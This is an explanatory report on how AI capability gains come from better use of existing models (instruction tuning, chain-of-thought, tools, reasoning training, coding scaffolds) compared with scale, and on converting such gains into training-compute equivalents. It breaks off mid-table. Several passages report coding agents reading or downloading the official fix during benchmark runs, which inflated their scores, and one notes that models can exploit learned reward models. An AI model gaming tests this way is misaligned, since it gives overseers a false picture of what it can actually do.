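# Capability elicitation gains and scale as drivers of AI adoption and demand

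## What does it mean to get more out of an existing AI model?

Developers can improve an AI system by training a larger model or by getting more out of one they already have. An *elicitation gain* is an improvement of the second kind, which comes from using or adapting the existing model better. For example, a chatbot can get better at arithmetic by working through a sum step by step before it answers, or by using a calculator. These gains often cost little compared with the initial training run and can reach customers through a software update, so forecasts of how much AI people will use need to account for them.

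### Training a model and running it

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token. In *pre-training*, a developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next token well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Training compute* is the number of calculations used in training.

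Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further on example answers, or lets it attempt tasks and rewards the good attempts (reinforcement learning). After that, the weights usually stay fixed. The computing power the model uses to produce each answer is called *inference compute*, and longer answers use more of it.

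For about a decade, most progress came from larger training runs. Developers had good reason to keep paying for them, because a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as they add compute, data and parameters. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by a team at Anthropic, points out that a developer can forecast the overall error of a model it has not yet built, but not which particular skills the model will have. Even so, a large run was a fairly safe investment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

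### One model, run in different ways

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for one set of weights under several settings. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, after which a user can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a short phrase in the instructions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, the model got 50.4% of problems right at low effort and 92.5% at high effort. With high effort and a Python interpreter, it reached 97.9%.

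A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little to find an answer it has to state immediately. Writing out steps first gives it more computation with each token and lets it read back its earlier results. The smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. With an interpreter, the model can also write a short program, which the surrounding software runs and returns the output as text, so the model no longer has to do long arithmetic itself. The interpreter raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 22.5 points at low effort and by 5.4 at high effort, where the largest possible gain was 7.5 points. The size of an elicitation gain therefore depends on what is already in place and on how much room for improvement the test leaves.

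Low effort still involves some reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning off in more recent models and ran them on the 2026 AIME. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7.3% with reasoning off, 89.7% at low effort and 97.0% at the highest setting tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, however, scored higher with reasoning off (79.7%) than at low effort (72.3%). A model with its hidden reasoning off can still write steps into its visible answer, which probably explains some of the difference between models.

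The last addition is a *scaffold*, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The scaffold turns a system that answers questions into an agent that can work on a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, gpt-oss-120b solved 47.9% at low effort and 62.4% at high effort.

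Scores like these can overstate how much a technique helps. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at the highest. But the project history that came with each task could contain the official fix, and the model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. They had only 44 tasks, so the margins of error are wide, but much of the apparent gain seems to have come from copying the fix.

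### Four changes that people run together

When a company announces that its AI has improved, any of four things may have happened.

| Change | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scale | Compute spent on the initial training run | Training methods | A developer trains a successor on ten times the compute |
| More efficient training | Methods and data, which yield a better base model for the same compute | Compute budget | A new design matches the old model with a third of the compute |
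| Better use of a trained model | Post-training, reasoning, tools, scaffold | Base model | gpt-oss-120b gets a Python interpreter |
| Wider use by people | Who uses the system, how often and for what | The system | An office that used AI for emails starts using it for accounts |

Elicitation gains are in the third row. They are easy to confuse with more efficient training, since both come from better methods and neither needs a bigger budget for chips, but elicitation doesn't improve the base model itself. Wider use is different again, because it can raise a company's revenue without changing any benchmark score. A new release often combines several of these changes, and outsiders see only a higher score and, later, higher sales.

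### Instruction tuning, reasoning and coding agents

Instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to do what users ask, is the clearest case of getting more out of an existing model. A base model given a quiz question may continue with more quiz questions, because pages with quiz questions tend to continue that way, even though it often already has the knowledge needed to answer. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) classify many forms of instruction following, formatting and style as capability elicitation, meaning that post-training stabilises something the model could already do.

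Reasoning training is harder to place. Here the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Does this bring out an ability or create one? Li and Liu start from a common form of the method, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Under that rule the best attainable probability of a response *y* is

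q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is its probability before training, R(y) its reward, β the strength of the penalty and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies what was already there. Suppose a model gives the right answer 2% of the time and one wrong answer otherwise, the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.2. The odds of a right answer go up by a factor of e⁵, about 148, from 1 in 49 against to roughly 3 to 1 on. The model now succeeds 75% of the time, which looks like a new skill. Had the right answer started at one in a million, the same training would have lifted it only to about one in 6,700.

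Li and Liu therefore distinguish *elicitation* from *creation* by what a model can practically produce within a finite number of attempts. Elicitation makes those responses more likely, while creation uses search, tools or outside information to let the model produce responses outside that range. The Python interpreter may well count as creation under their strict usage. The broader definition of an elicitation gain covers both, since neither requires a larger initial training run.

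The line is hard to apply in practice. A response that never appears in ten attempts may appear in ten thousand, so whether a model seems to have an ability depends on how many attempts are made. And, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before fine-tuning. They differ in how much data and compute the fine-tuning then needs. There is also evidence that post-training cannot supply every ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) recounts a controlled experiment in which a model that saw only error-free mathematics solutions in pre-training did not learn to correct mistakes, and post-training came too late to teach it.

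Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the most disputed case, because it is unclear how much of their performance comes from the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model under more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the test gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But on one benchmark of general assistant tasks, the switch helped some models and hurt others.

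Changing the scaffold seems to affect accuracy on coding tests much less than cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates for the same model stayed within eight percentage points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tested two products in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), and neither appeared to beat its default scaffolds. However, *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding work beyond fixing reported issues, found notable improvements when OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in their makers' scaffolds instead of a minimal one, though the models also made about 1.5 to 2 times as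 many tool calls.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because all of them compare one scaffold with another. Even a simple loop with a command line is a scaffold, and without any scaffold a model cannot open a file or run a test. The simple loop may provide most of the benefit on a well-specified bug, but less on work that needs a lot of exploration.

Developers can also train a model and its scaffold together. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b called a file-editing tool named apply_patch whenever it edited a file, even if the software didn't offer that tool, because it had picked up the habit in training. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may gain an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code. If so, no one can cleanly separate what post-training contributes to the product from what the software contributes.

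### Where the terms come from

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *post-training enhancements* in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They sorted these enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They measured each gain by the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training run. That is no longer a safe assumption, since a commenter on the forum LessWrong has estimated that the reinforcement learning behind xAI's Grok 4 used about as much compute as its pre-training.

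In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) divided AI progress into compute, algorithmic efficiency and *unhobbling*, as part of a forecast running to 2027. These are roughly the first three rows of the table. To explain unhobbling, he asked readers to imagine having to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind. He argued that models were in that position until developers let them work step by step. His list of unhobbling methods also includes training from human feedback, tools, scaffolds and the ability to take in longer texts.

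"Post-training enhancement" describes only when a technique is applied, but "unhobbling" implies that the model already had the ability and something was holding it back. The dispute over reasoning training is about whether the model already had the ability.

*Capability overhang* has two meanings, and writers do not always say which they intend. One is ability that a model has but no one has yet drawn out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the term this way in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the new model could do.

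People disagree about how much unused ability remains in current models. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a large amount remains because companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning has already brought out much of the ability that was easy to elicit, and guessed that spending far more on inference might provide early access to the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away. Another commenter asked for a single useful task that current models could do with better elicitation, and got a list of techniques instead. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that no such ability exists, since an ability nobody has found is hard to demonstrate.

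OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase in its other sense, to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's evidence is that a typical power user draws on seven times as much "thinking power" as a typical user.

GPT-5.6 Terra illustrates the difference between the two meanings. It scores 7% on contest mathematics with reasoning off and up to 97% with it on. OpenAI drew out that ability before releasing the model, so whether users benefit from it depends on their habits, knowledge and budget, and a better training method would not close the gap. Teaching people to use AI, however, would not uncover abilities that OpenAI itself has missed.

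This leaves two questions about elicitation gains. The first is how large they are compared with the gains from scale, and whether they can continue without scaling. The second is whether a more useful system increases total demand for AI by attracting new users and spending, or mostly takes work from other models.

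## Which past gains are cited, and what did each one do?

People who think elicitation gains matter usually cite five episodes: instruction tuning, chain-of-thought prompting, tools and scaffolds, reasoning training, and coding agents. AI systems became clearly more useful in each, but scale could explain the improvement if a developer released a larger model at the same time. The best evidence therefore comes from running the same base model with and without the technique. The early experiments, from 2021 to 2023, used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but forecasters still cite them.

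### Instruction tuning with human feedback

Like other base models, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often failed to do what a user asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 in three stages with the help of about 40 contractors and called the result InstructGPT.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
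2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. On another 31,000 prompts, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting far from where the first stage had left it, as in the formula that Li and Liu analyse.

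The reward model turns rankings into numbers. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. Contractors therefore only have to recognise the better of two answers, rather than write a perfect one.

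Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A good prompt gave GPT-3 part of this gain. Two researchers each spent an hour searching for text that would put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode, and when GPT-3 used the best prompt they found, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

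InstructGPT had GPT-3's architecture and started from its weights, with no increase in size, so scale cannot explain the result. But preference measures how well an answer suits a request, and a small model can be preferred without having the large model's knowledge. Scores on several public language benchmarks fell during the third stage, and Ouyang and colleagues mixed pre-training text back in to limit the drop. Many of the test prompts also came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The preference for InstructGPT held when the researchers tested prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

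### Chain-of-thought prompting

In 2022, people usually gave a model a new task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. For arithmetic, each example was a question followed by a number, so the model also replied with only a number, without writing out any intermediate steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept the same questions but rewrote the answers to show the reasoning steps before the final number.

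In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first gives the reasoning that Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then got a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With the standard prompt, it answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The researchers wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic tests.

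The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with short answers | Examples with worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Google's PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| Google's PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

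The largest PaLM model beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for this kind of problem and paired with a second model to check its answers. The technique helped most on problems with several steps. PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, but scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without it. The technique sometimes lowered scores, as when GPT-3 dropped from 79.5% to 73.5% on a test of common sense. Scores also varied with the wording of the examples. On a task that involved tracking a flipped coin, LaMDA, another Google model, scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's.

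One possible explanation for why worked steps help is that each extra token gives the model more computation. To test this, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem before answering. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 6.5% with short answers and 14.3% with worked steps. Putting the worked steps after the answer gave 6.1%. Extra tokens alone therefore did not help this model, and the steps had to contain reasoning and come before the answer.

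This is the cleanest of the five episodes because the researchers changed only the prompt. It also shows the dependence on scale most clearly. The small models produced fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse than before. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, although PaLM's score had already tripled at 62 billion. They presumed that the "GPT-3" in these tests was an InstructGPT model, in which case its gain came on top of the gain from instruction tuning.

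### Tools and early agents

A model that reasons well can still lack facts or make arithmetic mistakes. Tools were meant to fix this, and OpenAI had started with the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser for GPT-3. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a short summary of the state of the search. It replied with one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Software carried out the command and prepared the next summary, which was the model's only record of its earlier steps. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

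GPT-3 couldn't use a web browser from a prompt alone, because it hadn't learned the format of the commands. OpenAI collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions through the browser, and about 21,500 judgements on which of two answers was better. It used the examples to train the model to browse, and most of the judgements to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred these answers 56% of the time over answers from the people who had provided the examples, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit. Picking the best of 64 was a large part of the success, since judges preferred the selected answer to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time.

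WebGPT used existing GPT-3 models, so its gains didn't come from a larger model either. However, its headline results compare it with people, so they don't show how much the browser added. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, every WebGPT model answered truthfully more often than every plain GPT-3 model. But WebGPT also used human feedback and several attempts per question, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects from the browser's.

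Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, ran a better-controlled test. They took GPT-J, an existing model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it prepare its own lessons in using a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Given a handful of examples, GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. In a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, it could insert a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before the percentage. Software ran each call, and the researchers kept the call only if

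L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the words that follow when given the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. The threshold τ is the minimum reduction in error needed to keep a call. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls included. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, the software pauses generation, runs the tool and inserts the result.

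Access to a calculator greatly improved Toolformer's arithmetic. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 40.4% with its tools and 14.8% with them switched off. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. GPT-3 did better on general-knowledge questions, scoring 65.9% on the quiz set TriviaQA, compared with Toolformer's 48.8%. Toolformer's search engine was basic, and the model could make only one call per question, so it could not refine a search or pass one tool's output to another. Tools helped little on most tasks when the model had fewer than about 775 million parameters.

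The comparison between tools on and tools off is sound because the weights are the same, but the comparison with GPT-3 is much weaker. Schick and colleagues used the original GPT-3, without instruction tuning, and gave it no solved examples. Wei and colleagues had already got 70.3% on ASDiv from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, probably an instruction-tuned one, using eight examples without worked steps. Most of the advantage over the larger model therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. The same doubt applies to any report that a technique lets a small model match a large one, because the result depends on how much effort went into eliciting the large model's capabilities.

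After WebGPT and Toolformer, which answered questions, came agents that attempted whole tasks. Some of the early work on these agents went into giving them suitable controls. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) credits SWE-agent, an early scaffold for software work, with showing that carefully designed commands make a model significantly better at navigating a project, editing code and running tests. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition Labs presented Devin, a coding agent that solved about 13% of the problems on SWE-bench. *Introducing Devin*, a post on LessWrong, collects the reactions. One called the score incredible, and another pointed out that the competing models had received guidance and Devin had not. Comparing Devin with other models shows little about how much its scaffold contributed, because the models differ too. Measuring that contribution would have required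 running Devin's own model in a simpler scaffold.

### Reasoning training

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to imitate the steps that people write down. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that this limits the model, because written solutions tend to leave out the points where the writer checks a result or changes approach. Reasoning training instead rewards the model for reaching the right answer and lets it work out its own steps.

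OpenAI was first, with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that o1's accuracy on AIME problems rose smoothly with more computing for reinforcement learning and with more computing per answer. The model did far better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, on most reasoning tests. OpenAI ran o1 at the highest inference setting unless it stated otherwise, so the gain over GPT-4o reflects both the new training and much more computing per answer.

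Outsiders have to guess whether o1 was built on a new, larger model. The research group Epoch AI regards GPT-4o as the likely predecessor and thinks that early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. If so, o1 is a good example of an elicitation gain. Epoch AI estimates that its improvement on mathematics and science tests was roughly what ten times the training compute would have brought. The gain was uneven. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Epoch AI also compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models on the benchmarks where it had both. It found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them, and little on creative writing or on guessing where someone took a photograph.

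DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence, because the company named the base model and described the method. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped the usual stage of imitating human answers and went straight to reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, but didn't say how to reason. Simple automated rules rewarded correct mathematical answers, code that passed its tests, and responses in the right format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model like InstructGPT's because the model being trained can learn to get high scores from one without solving the problem.

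For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. As the model improves, right answers to this problem become more common and each gets a smaller A, and harder problems provide more of the signal. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

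Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A revised version of the paper puts the final score at 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the 71.0% to 86.7%. An early version of o1 scored 74.4% with one answer and 83.3% with this kind of vote. R1-Zero's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with no instruction to write more, and it began to stop in the middle of a solution, go back and try another approach. It was weaker than the early o1 at programming, with a rating of 1,444 on the competition site Codeforces against 1,843.

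The base model stayed the same throughout, so a larger pre-training run cannot explain the rise, but other factors can explain part of it. The 15.6% is a raw base model's score, and ordinary instruction tuning would probably have raised it somewhat. The later scores also came with far longer answers, so the model was using more inference compute per problem. And *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pre-training web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which the base model may have learned from. Whether the reinforcement learning added ability or brought out what was already there is a separate dispute.

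The public got the two kinds of progress almost together, as DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning models a month later. Most people used DeepSeek-R1 rather than R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions before the reinforcement learning and added further rounds of training afterwards. The fine-tuning at first lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%. R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, where checking each fix takes a long time and slows the training.

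### Coding agents

Unlike a chatbot, which sees only the code that a user pastes in, a coding agent can find out whether its fix works. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes how the agent finds the relevant code, runs tests, edits files and tests again, so it can use the error from a failed test to correct itself.

These products arrived together with new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, but Anthropic described it only as an upgraded version. Developers have since replaced the models inside their coding agents many times. Researchers have to hold the model fixed to learn what the scaffold contributes.

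In October 2026, Liu and Han tested seven models with three scaffolds in *What Does a Harness Buy?* Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of old work. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. The researchers ran many of the combinations twice without changes because an agent may get a different result when it repeats a task. They cut off the agents' internet access after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts in early runs.

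The table shows how many tasks four of the models each solved in one run, out of the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified. Annotators expected each of these 45 tasks to take a person more than an hour.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
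| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |

Results differ much more between models (the rows) than between scaffolds (the columns). In the median case, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same model and scaffold. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and the number of hard tasks it solved changed by at most one. With only 45 tasks, a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed, but a year of work on the scaffold evidently brought no large gain on this test.

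Gundlach and colleagues had speculated that Anthropic benefits from training Claude inside Claude Code. The results support this weakly at most. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds on the larger set, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did no better in Claude Code on the hard tasks.

Some combinations of scaffold and model did behave differently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs varied more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the least expensive.

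Two other recent experiments had similar results for success rates. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) moved four models from mini-SWE-agent to each of three other scaffolds on 58 chains of linked coding requests, and no move raised any model's success rate. Dan and colleagues calculated that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation between solved and failed attempts, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The three models in that analysis were fairly close in ability, so the model's share would probably be higher with a wider range of ability.

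*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), however, lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when it moved from SWE-agent to the scaffold of its developer, xAI, and a range of 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on another test. Most such figures come from single runs, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. That variation can't explain a 16-point gap, but a poor connection between scaffold and test might explain some of it. In another study they cite, a single scaffold went from 19.1% to 73.4% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark properly. Scaffolds may also matter more for weaker models. On the larger set of tasks, the only differences that Liu and Han could not show to be within 5 points involved the two Qwen models, which had the lowest scores.

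The clearest positive result comes from Lewis, who limited the model's context window, the amount of text it could read at once. The ordinary scaffold kept every search result and error log in the window until it filled up, and then the run ended. The improved version shortened old tool results as space ran out and told the model to try something else when it repeated a failing command. With a 20,480-token window, the improved version raised the number of tasks the same Qwen model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a 262,144-token window, the two versions solved similar numbers of tasks. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone take up about 16,600 tokens, so hardly anyone would run a current coding agent in the smaller window. The experiment is a good guide to what scaffolds did for models with small context windows, and to what they may still do on very long tasks.

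All of these experiments keep the basic loop, so they measure only what a scaffold adds to it, which is little for a strong model with plenty of room. The choice of model makes a much larger difference. In Claude Code, the weakest model solved 10 hard tasks and the strongest solved 37. *Position* (2026), a paper on how coding benchmarks assign credit, cites a similar finding that switching the model in a fixed scaffold changes the success rate by a factor of two to three.

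A model can improve without getting larger. Developers now train models extensively on agent work, and the resulting improvement counts as an elicitation gain if the base model stays the same. Some evidence suggests that this training makes a model dependent on the scaffold it was trained with. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points in another scaffold, while their base models varied far less. But companies rarely disclose whether a new release has a new base model, how large it is or how much reinforcement learning it received. This makes coding agents, the most up-to-date of the five examples, the hardest to credit to elicitation.

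## How do forecasters convert such gains into training compute?

These experiments measured gains in different units. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on word problems by 39 percentage points, while contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. To compare such gains with one another and with those from larger training runs, forecasters convert them into what Davidson and colleagues call the *compute-equivalent gain*.

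### From a score to an amount of compute

Suppose a model trained with compute C uses a technique and scores as well as a model trained with compute C′ that does not. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the developer would have needed five times the training compute to get the same score without the technique. Davidson and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique. The developer should have spent the compute efficiently, so that no smaller budget could have reached p.
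2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hardest because it usually concerns a model that nobody has trained. Researchers can fit a curve to the scores of models from one family and read C′ off it, but papers often test only two or three model sizes. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they mostly looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it.

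The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 29.9% of GSM8K problems with worked steps, while the 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9% without them. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 9 times as much compute. The smaller model still scored much higher, so the gain from worked steps on this test is equivalent to more than a 9-fold increase in training compute. The exact multiple is unknown because Google did not train a larger PaLM. Most figures in the survey are lower bounds of this kind.

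### A worked example

Suppose a base model scores 50% on a test, and scores rise with training compute along a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens out near 0% and 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

Here x is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute above the base model's, and 2 is the slope. Half an order of magnitude more compute, a factor of 3.2, takes the score to 73%. Ten times the compute takes it to 88%. A technique that lifts the base model to 73% therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.2, and one that lifts it to 88% has a gain of about 10. Solving the equation for compute gives the gain for any score s:

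gain = 10^(ln(s / (1 − s)) / 2)

| Score with the technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 73% | about 3.2 |
| 88% | about 10 |
| 95% | about 30 |
| 98% | about 88 |
| 99% | about 200 |

Near the top of the scale, small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. A rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to almost as large a factor as a rise from 50% to 73%. On a test with 100 questions, one more correct answer can raise the estimate from 88 to 200.

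The same distortion can make a smaller gain equivalent to more compute than a larger one. A Python interpreter raised gpt-oss-120b's AIME score by 22.5 points at low effort and by 5.4 points at high effort. If AIME scores followed this invented curve, the 22.5-point gain would be equivalent to 3.1 times the compute and the 5.4-point gain to 4.6 times, because the smaller gain took the model from 92.5% to 97.9%, where each point takes more compute.

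The compute-equivalent gain also depends on the slope of the curve. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models of different sizes and fitted a logistic curve to their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. They set the bottom of the curve at 25%, the score from guessing, and the top at 94%, because some questions are faulty. The fitted slope was about 0.8. With that slope, the rise from 50% to 73% in the example above would be equivalent to using 18 times the compute instead of 3.2 times. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the technique helps a lot, or that extra training compute does little to raise scores on that test.

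Fang and colleagues then let each model look up passages in the datasets it was trained on. This raised the smallest model's score from 48.7% to 60.6%. On the fitted curve, a model without lookup needs 5.3 times as much training compute to score 60.6%. This multiplier averaged 4.9 across the five models, though it varied with model size. This is much better evidence than a lower bound taken from another paper, because the models share a design and training method and differ mainly in compute.

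### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues reviewed fourteen examples and found that most had gains above 5 and many above 20. The table shows one or two examples from each of their five categories. It lists the one-time compute as a share of the compute for the initial training run, and the cost per answer as a multiple of the cost without the technique.

| Category | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per answer |
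|---|---|---|---|---|
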